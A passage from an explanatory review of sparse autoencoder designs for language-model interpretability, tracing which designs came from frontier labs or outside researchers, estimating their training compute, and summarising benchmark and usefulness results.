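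$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,a_t$$

where each latent learns its own $\lambda$, unrelated to the penalty weight of the same name. At $\lambda = 0.9$, a past activation loses half its effect in about seven tokens. At the maximum of 0.999, that takes about 690 tokens. Most latents learned short memories, but a small group kept information about the wider context. The slowest latents predicted the subject of a text nearly as well as latents that the researchers had selected using subject labels.

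Haoyan Luo and Mateja Jamnik were at Cambridge, and Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga was at Oxford. They ran their main experiments on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The running values make sparsity harder to compare, because a latent can still contribute after its new activation falls to zero. When the researchers limited the decoder to 20 values per token, its reconstructions stayed within the range of standard autoencoders.

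Distilled Matryoshka autoencoders address a different problem, which is that separate training runs often learn different latents. In *Iterative Distillation for Feature-Consistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling trained a Matryoshka autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B and kept the few early latents that contributed most to the model's predictions. They started a new run with those latents' encoder weights and repeated the process. After seven rounds, they had a core of 197 latents from a dictionary of about 65,000. Starting from this core improved several SAEBench scores.

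### Where the designs came from

| Design | First published | Where the authors worked | Largest model | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 2023 to June 2024 | Code library and Anthropic note, then Yale, Columbia and DeepMind | Pythia-1.4B in the full study | Shared |
| End-to-end | May 2024 | Apollo Research, University of Queensland | GPT-2 small | Outside |
| Switch | October 2024 | MIT, Oxford | GPT-2 small | Outside |
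| Crosscoder | October 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet | Lab |
| Cross-layer transcoder | October 2024 | Anthropic | Not stated | Lab |
| Skip transcoder | January 2025 | EleutherAI | Gemma 2 2B | Outside |
| Rational | June 2026 | Lehigh, later also Cornell | Gemma 2 2B | Outside |
| Persistent | July 2026 | Cambridge, Oxford | Gemma 2 2B | Outside |
| Distilled Matryoshka | 2026 | Unconfirmed | Gemma 2 2B | Unconfirmed |

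Five of the nine designs came from outside the frontier labs and two from Anthropic. Excluding the three designs from 2026, three came from outside and two from Anthropic, with credit for transcoders shared. The table is good evidence that people can invent new designs without a lab job or a closed model, since none of the outside teams used a language model larger than Gemma 2 2B. It can't show whether lab employees or outsiders are more inventive, because it doesn't account for how many people in each group worked on the problem. The two Anthropic designs also came from the same note, so they are not independent examples.

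### How the sample could mislead

Labs may have designs that they never published. In its January 2024 update, Anthropic's team wrote that some of the points were too minor to ever become a paper. The same update included the transcoder idea, and if the team had kept it private, Dunefsky and colleagues might have received more of the credit. Ideas can also take years to appear in print. Lindsey and colleagues published the crosscoder in 2024, and they traced the goal of comparing two models' internals to a team at OpenAI in 2018.

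Hiring also affects the count. Hoagy Cunningham was an outside researcher in 2023, but in October 2024 the crosscoder team thanked Cunningham as a colleague at Anthropic. When labs hire successful outsiders, anything they invent afterward counts as lab work, even if they could have had the same ideas elsewhere.

Outside designs, however, may look better than they are because nobody has tested them at scale. End-to-end training and rational activations could make little difference on larger models, as Anthropic's ghost grads did. The table lists these designs as inventions, but it doesn't show that they would improve an autoencoder for a frontier model.

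Designs from labs probably become famous more easily. Yin and colleagues compared their design with ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU because these were widely used and had trained versions available to download. They did not test ProLU, BatchTopK or end-to-end training. Choices like this keep attention on the same few designs, and a lab has the resources to train and release many autoencoders. This would help explain why labs account for three of the five famous designs but only two of the nine here. Choosing the recent examples mostly from university papers would produce the same difference.

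## What did outside researchers need from the labs?

Two of the five best-known designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, came mainly from people who didn't work at AI labs. But the last author on both papers, Neel Nanda, led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and most of the experiments used language models that Google or OpenAI had released. How strongly these designs suggest that outsiders can manage without a lab depends on what this help contributed and whether it could have come from elsewhere.

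### Mentors

Nanda is also the last author on the Gated and JumpReLU papers. In machine learning, the last author is usually the senior researcher who supervised the work, so author order is weak evidence of who had the idea.

Printed affiliations can hide this kind of link. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, appeared at NeurIPS in December 2024 and lists all eight authors, including Nanda, at Google DeepMind. The BatchTopK paper, by Bussmann and colleagues, appeared at a workshop at the same conference but gives no affiliation for Nanda, so nothing on its first page connects it to a frontier lab.

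| Person | Work | Position at the time | Closest link to a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glen Taggart | ProLU, April 2024 | Independent | Had trained in Nanda's MATS programme |
| Bart Bussmann | BatchTopK, July 2024; Matryoshka, December 2024 | Independent, in MATS | Nanda was his mentor |
| Patrick Leask | The same two projects | Durham University, in MATS | Nanda was his mentor |
| Noa Nabeshima | Matryoshka, December 2024 | Independent, on a grant | Advice from staff at OpenAI and Anthropic |
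| Adam Karvonen | Joint Matryoshka paper, 2025 | MATS alumnus | Nanda was a co-author |

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) state in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* that Nanda helped with decisions about implementation and experimental design, and helped edit and frame the post, but Tom White first suggested the Matryoshka design.

The record for BatchTopK is less detailed. Bussmann wrote only that the work took place in Nanda's "stream" of MATS, the group of fellows Nanda supervised. Nanda could have suggested the idea or just approved it.

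MATS also gave its fellows much of what a job would have. A cohort spends 12 weeks in Berkeley, and some fellows continue for 6 to 12 months in London. MATS lists Bussmann and Leask as fellows on its page for the BatchTopK paper, which they wrote with Nanda. The two developed their Matryoshka version during the extension, with a mentor and a research manager (Matthew Wearden). Taggart had a grant but no team, and ProLU stalled when illness and family problems interrupted the work. The difference suggests that outsiders need some of the support that comes with a job, and that a training programme can provide it.

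A mentor doesn't have to work at a frontier lab either. Lee Sharkey supervised Benjamin Wright's work on shrinkage from outside the labs.

### Money

None of the outside teams named a frontier lab as a funder. AI Safety Support paid for Bussmann and Leask's MATS extension and their research. Lightspeed Grants funded Nabeshima, and Bussmann and colleagues credit both funders in the joint Matryoshka paper. Nanda arranged funding for Taggart, but only after Taggart had published ProLU.

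These grants paid more for researchers' time than for hardware. Taggart applied for more than four times as much for salary as for computing, which seems sensible given how little computing the experiments needed.

### Conversations between labs and outsiders

Labs and outside researchers talked to each other a good deal before they published. In the joint Matryoshka paper, Bussmann and colleagues thank 16 people for feedback, advice, edits, discussions and support, including Leo Gao of OpenAI and Adly Templeton of Anthropic. They thank everyone together, so we can't tell what Gao or Templeton contributed. Others on the list, such as Taggart and Logan Riggs Smith, had worked on sparse autoencoders outside the labs.

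In June 2024, Gao and colleagues thanked Nabeshima, Taggart, Riggs and Sharkey in the TopK paper. The 19 people they thanked also included staff from both rival labs, such as Chris Olah and Templeton at Anthropic and Nanda and Vikrant Varma at DeepMind. The group working on sparse autoencoders was fairly small, and an outsider in it could hear from all three labs.

Affiliations in this group changed quickly. Hoagy Cunningham, a former outside researcher, co-authored Anthropic's May 2024 paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, so he was at a rival lab when OpenAI thanked him in June.

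Some connections were older than the labs' work on sparse autoencoders. Gao and Nabeshima had both worked on The Pile, a large public text collection that the EleutherAI collective released around the end of 2020. Gao later led OpenAI's work on TopK, and both Taggart and Bussmann's team trained autoencoders on text from The Pile.

Outside researchers also helped each other. Nabeshima and Arunim Agarwal gave feedback on *ProLU* before Taggart posted it, and Mason Krug edited the grant proposal that the post developed from. Taggart later gave Nabeshima an unpublished method for steering training towards a chosen L0, which Nabeshima used in the Matryoshka experiments.

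Public comments made it easy for strangers to contact each other. Commenting on *ProLU*, an OpenAI researcher wrote that the company had been working on very similar things, and asked what the learned biases looked like and how Taggart had chosen the gradients. Taggart offered to send the trained weights. OpenAI gained as much from this exchange as Taggart did, since it included ProLU among the rival designs in its TopK paper.

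These contacts make it hard to call anyone completely independent, but they are weak evidence that the labs supplied the ideas. Nabeshima said two published papers, from 2014 and 2022, inspired Matryoshka, and people could read both without ever having spoken to anyone at OpenAI.

### Open models

Researchers need a model's activations to train a sparse autoencoder, and they need its weights to get those activations. For BatchTopK, the weights came from OpenAI. In the July post, Bussmann used only GPT-2 small, which was then five years old. Google released Gemma 2 2B at the end of that month, so the team could only have used it to test a design they had already published.

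Nabeshima trained the four-layer language model used in the first Matryoshka experiments, and so depended even less on released models. Training took three passes over about 300 million tokens of children's stories. If the model's layers have the usual layout, this needed roughly $2 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations, about a fifth of what one of the large Matryoshka autoencoders for Gemma needed. An outsider with one GPU could therefore have invented this design even if no lab had released a model.

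Closed models still played a small part. Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li had used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write the stories. Bussmann and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model, to describe 1,000 latents from each autoencoder and predict when they would be active. Any paying customer can use a closed model in these ways, because neither use requires the model's weights or activations.

Gemma mattered more for convincing other people. Results from a model trained on children's stories don't show whether a design helps with general text, and in the joint paper, Matryoshka had no clear advantage on a chess model. On Gemma, the team found that the differences between versions of the design were larger with dictionaries of about 65,000 latents than with about 16,000. Someone limited to very small models and dictionaries could have had the right idea and underestimated how much it helped.

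Outside researchers could have used EleutherAI's larger Pythia models, which had been public since 2023, instead of Google's. They would have lost some ready-made comparisons, but the experiments would have worked in much the same way.

Labs relied on other people's open models too, as DeepMind did when it tested the Gated design partly on Pythia-2.8B.

### Shared code and ready-made comparisons

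To show that a new design is better, researchers have to compare it with the old ones, and training those can take more work than inventing the new one. Bussmann and colleagues trained only the Matryoshka autoencoders, because SAEBench had already trained the six rival designs. Training each rival at five levels of sparsity, as they did for Matryoshka, would have taken 30 more runs.

The team added its training code to dictionary_learning, a public library on Sam Marks's GitHub account. Marks had announced a set of open-source dictionaries and training tools in 2023, before any of the five designs appeared. A library like this lets someone test a new design without rewriting the data loading or most of the training loop.

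Much, but not all, of this shared infrastructure came from outside the frontier labs. Karvonen was SAEBench's first author, and its 14 authors included Nanda and Arthur Conmy, one of the Gated paper's two lead authors. Karvonen helped Bussmann's team use SAEBench's tests in December, then co-authored the joint paper.

Labs also used outsiders' tools. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used an open-source visualisation library to display latents for a study in which people rated them without knowing which design each came from. Taggart used a copy of The Pile that Alan Cooney had already split into tokens, and Anthropic's published method for restarting dead latents.

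### How much computing did the Matryoshka autoencoder need?

The published settings are enough to estimate the amount of computing. In their main experiments, Bussmann and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens, using activations with 2,304 numbers each and 65,536 latents. The encoder and decoder each contain $2304 \times 65{,}536$ weights, or about 151 million.

For every token, each of the six or so large matrix calculations in a training step takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. The total for one autoencoder is therefore about

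$$6 \times 2 \times 2304 \times 65{,}536 \times (5 \times 10^8) \approx 9 \times 10^{17}$$

operations. Producing the activations costs about the same again. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers with roughly 2 billion parameters between them, and the team took activations from the middle of the model, so only half the layers had to run. At two operations per parameter, 1 billion parameters and 500 million tokens come to $10^{18}$ operations.

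An A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, can do about $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second at peak in 16-bit arithmetic. If it reaches a third of that in practice, it would finish both parts in a little over five hours. The nested reconstructions lengthened training by about 50%, which raises the estimate to about eight hours. The autoencoder's weights, gradients and optimiser values take up about 5 gigabytes, which fits easily in the GPU's memory.

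Real runs often take longer than this kind of estimate. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that generating activations or reading saved ones from disk took up much of the training time. Even if a run took three times as long as estimated, it would finish in a day and cost about $50 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

Hans Peter and Anders Søgaard nevertheless say in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* that sparse autoencoders take a lot of computation, especially when researchers need several sizes. The two views are compatible because the total computation depends mostly on the number of runs. Bussmann's team trained five main autoencoders and then tried variants on 200 million tokens each. If the team tried 50 variants, those shorter runs would have taken one GPU about a week at the rate above. A researcher who also had to tune six rival designs would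 need several times as long.

### Comparison with OpenAI's runs

The same formula gives rough figures for the other projects. The table counts only the autoencoders, not the language models that supplied the activations, and assumes a GPU that does $10^{14}$ operations a second.

| Project | Latents | Runs | Operations | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProLU | 12,288 | 108 | $5 \times 10^{18}$ | 14 hours |
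| BatchTopK, first sweep | 3,072 to 24,576 | 24 | $2.5 \times 10^{18}$ | 7 hours |
| Matryoshka, main Gemma runs | 65,536 | 5 | $4.5 \times 10^{18}$ | 13 hours |
| OpenAI's ReLU baseline on GPT-2 small | 32,768 | 40 | $6 \times 10^{20}$ | 10 weeks |
| OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4 | 16 million | 1 | $2 \times 10^{22}$ to $10^{23}$ | 5 to 31 years |

The figures for BatchTopK and the ReLU baseline assume that the teams trained every combination of settings they listed. For the baseline, those settings included two schedules for resetting dead latents, and the figure also assumes the smaller of the two dictionary sizes in OpenAI's comparisons. The GPT-2 small runs would have used the GPU less efficiently than the larger ones, so they probably took longer than shown.

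OpenAI has not published the width of GPT-4's activations, so the estimate assumes 12,288 numbers, the width of the largest GPT-3 model. If the true width were half that, the estimate would halve. The upper figure applies if the software carries out every multiplication, and the lower one applies if OpenAI's sparse kernels achieved their full theoretical saving, so that the only computation left was the encoder's scoring of every latent.

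On these assumptions, the GPT-4 autoencoder took between 18,000 and 110,000 times as many operations as one Matryoshka autoencoder for Gemma. It would also have had about 400 billion weights, and training it would have required more than 6 terabytes of memory, or at least 80 large GPUs. An outsider could not have trained it on one machine, even over decades.

The three outside projects, by contrast, differ in size by at most a factor of two, and each would fit into about a day of GPU time. They may have been this small partly because the inventors couldn't afford more, but they were evidently large enough to find designs that later held up in other people's tests.

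The ReLU baseline shows the everyday advantage of working at a lab better than the GPT-4 run does. It used a small public model, and OpenAI used about 240 times as much computing on it as Bussmann's first sweep used for both of its designs. An outsider had enough computing to invent BatchTopK but would have struggled to tune the alternatives as thoroughly, so Bussmann warned that the first result might be a fluke.

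### Are these designs partly lab products?

The argument that outside researchers depended on the labs is strongest for BatchTopK, because Bussmann's team modified OpenAI's published method under a DeepMind supervisor. Without that method and supervision, the team would at least have started later.

The Matryoshka design depended only partly on the labs. David Chanin's group had shown absorption in a real language model partly by studying autoencoders that DeepMind had released for Gemma. But Nabeshima could see the same gaps in autoencoders trained on a home-made model, and used neither BatchTopK nor Gemma to build the first version.

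Most of what the labs contributed was public. It would be odd to share credit for a design because it drew on public work, since that would make TopK partly a University of Toronto product and JumpReLU partly a University of Montreal one. Papers and released weights explain why a design became possible at a certain time, but not why one person came up with it and others didn't, since everyone had access to them.

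Mentoring is harder to dismiss as a need, because Nanda can mentor only a few people. He also learned part of what he knew by leading a team that trained autoencoders with a lab's computing power, so his fellows benefited indirectly from resources they could not use themselves. For example, he could have warned them against approaches that had already failed at DeepMind, though there is no record of whether he did.

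BatchTopK would probably have appeared even if DeepMind had not allowed its staff to mentor outsiders, since Kola Ayonrinde published nearly the same method without a lab co-author, though from within the same training programme. The evidence is stronger for Matryoshka, because Nabeshima published first and had no lab mentor. Mentoring seems to have led to earlier publication and better experiments, but an experienced researcher at a university or a non-profit could have offered much the same help.

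## What did the labs' large-scale tests establish?

The outside inventors could test their designs on small open models, but only lab staff could test them on the internals of GPT-4 or Claude. Anthropic has argued publicly that this kind of access matters for safety. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company says it expects larger models to behave in ways that nobody predicted from smaller ones, so it wants to study the largest models directly. An Anthropic researcher wrote in *The Checklist*, an essay on the company's plans, that its ability to do safety work "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology". On this view, a shortage of computing power or a failed training run would set back safety research too.

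Some interpretability methods, including ghost grads, have failed to carry over to larger models. In August 2024, Emmanuel Ameisen and Joshua Batson at Anthropic tried having a language model describe its own latents. They replaced X in a prompt such as "The meaning of the word X is" with a latent's direction and let the model finish the sentence. On an 18-layer model, this gave good descriptions of simple concepts such as "big" and "sport". It sometimes worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, but they found that it succeeded less often on larger models and depended more on how strongly they scaled the direction. Tests on a large open model might have shown the same trend.

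*Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of its production model Claude 3 Sonnet, is the best-known example of what access to a frontier model makes possible. The team found readable latents, and according to Shi and colleagues, the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance at all three dictionary widths. The autoencoders used the original design, ReLU with an L1 penalty. The study is therefore good evidence that this design, with better training, works on a large model, but it doesn't show which of the later designs is better.

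### Anthropic's comparison of the designs

In June 2024, Anthropic's Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly, writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread, compared two of the later designs, TopK and Gated autoencoders, with the company's standard ones. Anthropic's tanh penalty had improved reconstruction earlier that year but produced latents that were hard to interpret, and Cunningham and Conerly wanted to know whether the new designs had the same problem.

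Both designs had much lower error than the standard autoencoder at the same L0, and their errors were about equal. The result is fairly convincing because Anthropic had spent more effort tuning the standard autoencoder, which should have favoured that design.

The team then scored 100 latents by hand without knowing which run each one came from. Each latent got a score from 1 to 5 for how consistent its activating texts were, and another for how complex its meaning was. The scorers did not see the weakest activations, because the pattern of those activations would have revealed the design. There was no clear difference in scores between the runs. An automated test on 200 to 250 latents from each of four runs gave a similar result. A Gated autoencoder and a TopK one with $k = 20$ scored as well as a standard one whose reconstruction was much worse.

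TopK produced more latents that fired very often. At an L0 of about 38, the standard autoencoder had 13 latents that fired on more than 1% of tokens, and the Gated one had 8. TopK had 54 at $k = 20$ and 261 at $k = 50$. At $k = 100$, dozens of latents fired on more than 10% of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. Cunningham and Conerly took this as a reason to keep $k$ low, which TopK's better reconstruction made practical.

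In August, Anthropic compared six versions of the autoencoder by giving Claude 3 Haiku two tests. In the first, Anthropic showed Claude texts that activated a latent, then two new sentences that differed in a single concept, such as photosynthesis, and asked which sentence activated the latent. In the second, it showed Claude examples for two latents and asked which latent a further text would activate.

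All the newer designs did better than the original, but their scores were so close to each other that the team warned against reading much into the differences. The team suggested that ease of use and robustness at larger scale might matter more. Even the tanh penalty no longer produced an unusual number of unreadable latents, probably because of other changes to the training recipe.

The team described the language model in the August tests as medium-sized and "non-frontier". The comparisons therefore relied more on Anthropic's staff and computing power than on its best models, and a well-funded outside group could have run similar tests on an open model.

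By January 2025, Anthropic had adopted DeepMind's JumpReLU and combined it with its own tanh penalty. It also used the substitute gradient to train all the autoencoder's weights instead of only the thresholds. The team had not extensively tested each choice separately, and it published the recipe in a note as a starting point for outside groups. The note has no comparison with TopK or Gated, so we don't know whether Anthropic's design performed better than either.

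### Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind used JumpReLU in a much larger project, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). The team trained more than 400 autoencoders on Gemma 2 and released them to the public. They cover three places in every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The total is over 2,000 if versions with different levels of sparsity are counted separately. Each was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

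Gemma Scope used over 20% as much computing as the training of GPT-3. GPT-3 took roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so Gemma Scope took at least $6 \times 10^{22}$. That is more than 10,000 times the estimate for the five main Matryoshka autoencoders on Gemma, and within the estimated range for OpenAI's single autoencoder on GPT-4. Gemma Scope's stored activations filled about 20 pebibytes of disk space.

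Lieberum and colleagues needed much of their compute because they trained so many autoencoders. With the activations already on disk, they could process a batch for an autoencoder with 131,000 latents in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At 4,096 tokens per batch, 8 billion tokens would take about 24 hours. A university group could train a few autoencoders at that scale, but not 2,000.

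The team used the same learning rate and threshold window $\varepsilon$ for every run, and JumpReLU trained successfully across many layers, widths and model sizes. This is good evidence that the design is robust. But the team did not train rival designs at this scale. Its charts comparing the interpretability of JumpReLU, TopK and Gated latents came from the earlier JumpReLU paper.

In the release's tests, autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B also worked on the chat version. They raised its prediction loss only slightly more than autoencoders trained on the chat version's own activations did. Outside researchers studying a chat model may therefore not need to train new autoencoders for it.

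### Gemma Scope 2

DeepMind's next release combined ideas from all three frontier labs and several outside groups. McDougall and colleagues trained autoencoders for the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

| Component | Where it came from | Test in the technical paper |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | DeepMind | No results for a rival design |
| Matryoshka loss | Nabeshima and Bussmann's team | No results without it |
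| End-to-end finetuning of a few autoencoders | Apollo Research and Adam Karvonen | No results |
| Skip connections in transcoders | EleutherAI | Results with and without them |
| Cross-layer transcoders | Anthropic | Comparison with single-layer transcoders |
| Crosscoders | Anthropic | No results for a rival design |
| Sparse kernels | OpenAI | No timings |

In a controlled comparison, transcoders with skip connections reconstructed more accurately than transcoders without them at the same L0. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends using skip connections for this reason.

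The Matryoshka loss had no such control. McDougall and colleagues wrote in the announcement that they used it because earlier work had shown that it reduces absorption. They did not measure absorption themselves, and checked only whether early latents fired more often than later ones. Early latents did fire more often, but the loss should have that effect whether or not it reduces absorption. They also listed as an open problem whether Matryoshka autoencoders help with feature splitting. DeepMind's use of the loss shows that an experienced team trusted the existing evidence, but it doesn't add to that evidence.

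The loss also influenced how the team built its larger tools. Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train from scratch, so the team started them from trained single-layer dictionaries. Matryoshka training puts the most important latents first, so the team could take only the first part of each dictionary. At first this selected many near-duplicate latents from different layers. The team fixed this by going through the layers in order and, for each latent it chose, excluding the most similar ones in later layers.

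BatchTopK may have played a part as well. In an appendix, McDougall and colleagues write that they typically trained multi-layer models with BatchTopK, because sparse kernels run efficiently when the number of active latents is known in advance, and then converted the models to JumpReLU. They also call the BatchTopK training an experiment and describe the final release as containing only JumpReLU autoencoders. Both statements could be true if the team converted the models before releasing them, but it's unclear how much of the release used BatchTopK or the kernels.

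The reference list in the Gemma Scope 2 technical paper includes neither the Matryoshka papers nor the BatchTopK ones, although Neel Nanda co-wrote the technical paper as well as work on both designs. A reader who first met these two designs in Gemma Scope 2 could easily think that DeepMind had invented them. For the skip connections, the technical paper credits Dunefsky and colleagues instead of EleutherAI.

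The release was also less of a test at scale than the size of its largest model suggests. The team trained autoencoders on a model with 27 billion parameters, but its published results on reconstruction, interpretability and the order of Matryoshka latents come mainly from the 1-billion-parameter model.

### SAEBench

To compare designs fairly, one team has to train them all the same way, as Adam Karvonen and colleagues did for *SAEBench*. Their group included DeepMind's Nanda and Conmy, as well as David Chanin, who had identified absorption, and Kola Ayonrinde, who had developed Mutual Choice. Shi and colleagues count more than 200 autoencoders in *SAEBench*, covering seven designs, three widths and six levels of sparsity. Karvonen's group scored them on eight measures, including reconstruction, interpretability and how well a few latents could detect a known concept.

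With about 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka came first on five of the eight measures, although its reconstruction was only average. Wider dictionaries improved reconstruction and interpretability for every design but worsened absorption for all except Matryoshka.

The results support only some of the original papers' claims. BatchTopK did better than TopK at low L0, and Matryoshka had low absorption, though the Matryoshka result isn't independent evidence because Bussmann and colleagues used the same tests. JumpReLU did worse than TopK at L0 below 100, whereas DeepMind had found it at least as good. DeepMind had used a larger language model and 16 times as many training tokens. Training adjusts JumpReLU's thresholds using only scores close to them, so the design may need longer training, though nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

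Small differences between scores may also be noise. Chanin's 2026 audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated the tests on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. Shi and colleagues report that the scores varied by as little as 0.2% on tests that detect concepts and as much as 23% on one that switches concepts off. By the audit's rule, two single scores must differ by about 3.9 times the usual variation for the difference to be reliable. That threshold is under 1% for the steadiest test but about 90% for the noisiest. When the audit compared similar autoencoders using three seeds, only 7 of 34 test settings distinguished them better than chance.

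A good score doesn't always show that an autoencoder has learned much, either. Korznikov and colleagues froze either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values and trained the rest. In another version, they let the decoder directions move only slightly. Shi and colleagues report that these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test that edits facts about a subject, the restricted ones scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. Trained and frozen directions did produce different results on a test that controls how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. Much therefore depends on which test researchers use to rank the designs.

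### Matched comparisons and repeat runs

Gated and end-to-end autoencoders each need roughly half as many active latents as the original design, but they reduce the number in different ways. Shi and colleagues found no study that compared the two under the same conditions or tested whether their reductions add together when the methods are combined. Published rankings of Gated and TopK autoencoders conflict, partly because the teams used different methods to match dictionary widths and handle dead latents.

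One recent outside study happens to provide a control for the Matryoshka loss. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted to know how much data an autoencoder needs. They worked at IBM, the Indian Institute of Science and the University of Virginia, and their largest language model was Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Their full-data results for it include three designs with the same width and nearly the same L0:

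| Design | L0 | Absorption | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 87 | 12.0% | 98.9% |
| JumpReLU | 88 | 16.7% | 98.7% |
| Matryoshka with BatchTopK | 86 | 2.6% | 98.4% |

The first and last rows differ mainly in the nested loss, so comparing them comes close to the test that Gemma Scope 2 lacked. At an L0 of about 175, Matryoshka again had the least absorption, at 2.1%. This extends the original result to a larger model from a different company.

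The table shows single runs, though, and absorption also depended on the amount of data. A BatchTopK autoencoder trained on 1% of the data had only 2.6% absorption. Some of BatchTopK's absorption may develop late in training, or the test may miss it in autoencoders that have learned less.

Ghosh and colleagues also asked whether autoencoders with less data learned the same latents as those with more. They paired each latent from a smaller run with one from the 500-million-token run. For a match, the encoder and decoder directions both had to be similar, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. With 50 million tokens on Qwen3-8B, these shares of latents had a match:

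| Minimum similarity | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 62% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 49% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 18% |

BatchTopK did better at the two lower thresholds and ReLU at the strictest one, so which design looks more reproducible depends on the threshold. The published matching results cover only these two designs, so they can't show whether the other redesigns made latents more reproducible. The two designs may also have had different L0 values.

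Even autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens recovered nearly as much of the language model's performance as those trained on 500 million. But on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the BatchTopK latents from the 5-million-token run had a match at a similarity of 0.7. Two autoencoders can therefore reconstruct a model's activity about equally well while dividing it into quite different parts. This is a problem for anyone who wants to treat a single latent as a real unit of the model.

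### Did better autoencoders prove more useful?

In 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Classifiers that used autoencoder latents did worse than simple linear probes, which learn one direction directly from labelled examples. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It still released Gemma Scope 2 for others to use, but Google DeepMind noted the lower priority in the announcement. McDougall and colleagues also wrote that they were less excited about research into new autoencoder designs.

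Other groups found similar results. Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers under difficult conditions, such as scarce data and wrong labels. Shi and colleagues report that in these tests, ordinary logistic regression did better than the autoencoders on average in every condition, although the autoencoders did better on some datasets. Wu and colleagues compared ways of detecting concepts and steering a model's output, and found that autoencoders were not competitive with prompting, finetuning or probes. On a chess model, the best autoencoders scored 0.48 for detecting facts about the board, while linear probes scored 0.98.

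These results make it hard to argue that better reconstruction made sparse autoencoders comparably more useful. But the tasks favour probes, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. Sparse autoencoders are meant to help people find concepts they didn't know to look for, and few of these tests measure that.

Results from new fields are also mixed. In *VFUSE*, Yu and Olson (2026) trained Matryoshka autoencoders with BatchTopK on two open protein models, using an L40 GPU and the public dictionary_learning code. Michael Yu worked at a biotechnology company and Matthew Olson was independent. The autoencoders explained 96.9% of the variance. In one layer of the protein design model, their latents improved the detection of hazardous proteins from 0.763 to 0.817, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the two earlier layers tested,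 the latents made little difference or did slightly worse. The study shows that the two outside designs have spread to protein research, but accurate reconstruction again did not guarantee better detection.

At least one lab is still interested in new designs. In June 2026, Anthropic published work from its programme for research fellows on another variant, turn-averaged sparse autoencoders.

### Open models and closed ones

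For most of the five designs, the main studies report only public tests on open models. Other people can repeat these tests, but the tests don't show whether the designs work on the closed models that labs sell.

| Design | Largest model used | Largest model in a comparison of designs |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Gated | Probably GPT-4 | Probably GPT-4 |
| JumpReLU | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 2 9B |
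| BatchTopK | Qwen3-8B, possibly Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3-8B |
| Matryoshka | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3-8B |

OpenAI's work on GPT-4 is the only clear case of a lab publishing a comparison of these designs on a closed frontier model. Anthropic may have tested JumpReLU on Claude before adopting it, but it did not name any language model in its January 2025 note.

Outsiders also have to take results from closed models largely on trust. Anthropic's researchers used a related tool to trace the computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku and judged that they had gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Shi and colleagues point out that outside researchers can examine the methods behind such results but can't easily reproduce the results without the model. By contrast, anyone can download Gemma or Qwen and check the absorption figures.

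Both closed weights and cost limit larger tests. Open-weight models with far more than 27 billion parameters now exist, so an outside group could compare the five designs on one of them without a lab's permission. But the group would have to pay to run the model over hundreds of millions of tokens and to train several versions of each design.
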